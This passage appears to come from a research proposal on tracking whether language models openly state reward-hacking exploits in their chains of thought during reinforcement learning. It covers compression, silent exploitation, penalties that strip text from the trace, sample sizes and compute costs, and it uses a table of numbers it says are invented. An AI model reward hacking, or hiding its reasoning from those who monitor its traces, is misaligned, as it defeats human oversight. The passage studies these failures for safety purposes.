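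Even with this schedule, the model has already learned to hack by the time it meets B, so it may find B faster and reason about it less than it did about A. Comparing the first checkpoints for B with those for A would show how much this matters. A few extra runs could also keep the gap for A closed until step 600, so that the model meets its first exploit late in training.

### An example at step 800

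The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the model uses A in 90% of attempts and B in 80%, but B became common only around step 760, so the model has earned reward about 40,000 times from A and about 2,000 times from B. The table gives trace dependence in percentage points.

| Course | A: verbalization rate | A: trace dependence | B: verbalization rate | B: trace dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
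| Compression | 6% | 4 | 88% | 72 |
| Silent from the start | 4% | 5 | 5% | 6 |
| Reasoning stays needed | 93% | 81 | 90% | 74 |
| Vestigial reasoning | 89% | 5 | 90% | 73 |
| Text removed by pressure on the trace | 12% | 64 | 41% | 70 |

With exploit A alone, compression and silence from the start look almost the same. Exploit B distinguishes them because it is new, and under compression the model still reasons openly about a new exploit.

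The last row applies only to runs with a length or KL penalty. A penalty could also remove text that the model no longer needed. In that case, A might have a verbalization rate of 12% with the penalty and 89% without it, with a trace dependence of 5 in both cases. That result would mean that practice made the exploit reflexive and the penalty then removed the leftover text, which is roughly what the two-route model predicts.

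The sample size determines which of these differences a researcher can detect. With 200 exploiting episodes and a verbalization rate of 50%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.069$$

or about ±7 percentage points. This is easily enough to tell 6% from 89%. Trace dependence compares two rates, so its margin is larger, at about ±10 points if both rates are near 50% and each comes from 200 attempts. With 1,000 attempts for each rate, it is about ±4 points. A trace dependence of 4 points could then be zero, so researchers should decide in advance how small a fall counts as reflexive. Ten points would be a workable limit. These margins also cover only the sampling within one model. Runs with different seeds may follow different courses, and averaging them could produce a moderate verbalization rate that no single run had.

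### Practical obstacles

Most of the compute would go to training. Thirty runs of 1,400 steps with 256 attempts each would require about 10.8 million attempts. With 60 checkpoints per run and 250 full traces for each exploit, the measurements would add about 900,000 traces, plus the forced answers, which are short. Measurement alone can still take a lot of compute. Bürger and colleagues used about 5,000 GPU-hours on models of up to 31 billion parameters, without any reinforcement learning.

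Some exploits also spread too quickly for the early checkpoints to be useful. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with hints, even the hardest version reached nearly full reward within about 37 steps, so the protocol saves a checkpoint every two steps after a gap opens. *SimHack* might help with the timing, since it uses a few reference runs to predict when hacking will begin in runs that haven't started. A lower learning rate would slow the transition but also lengthen the run.

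The opposite problem is that the exploit may hardly appear. Models seldom follow complex hints before training, and if only 2% of attempts use the exploit, a researcher needs 10,000 attempts to collect 200 exploiting episodes. The early checkpoints, where the exploit is rare, are also where it matters most whether the model reasoned its way to the exploit. Using questions that the model can almost never solve honestly would make the exploit spread sooner, as it did in the AISI runs. Fine-tuning the model on examples of cheating would too, but the examples would teach it either to state the exploit or to use it without comment, which would partly determine the result.

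Small models pose a similar problem because many never mention their exploits in their chains of thought, which leaves no stated reasoning to disappear during training. Before starting a long run, researchers could train one seed until the exploit first becomes common and read the chains of thought. If the exploit is stated in fewer than about half of the episodes that use it, or if the exploit rate stays high without a chain of thought, they should choose a harder exploit or another model.
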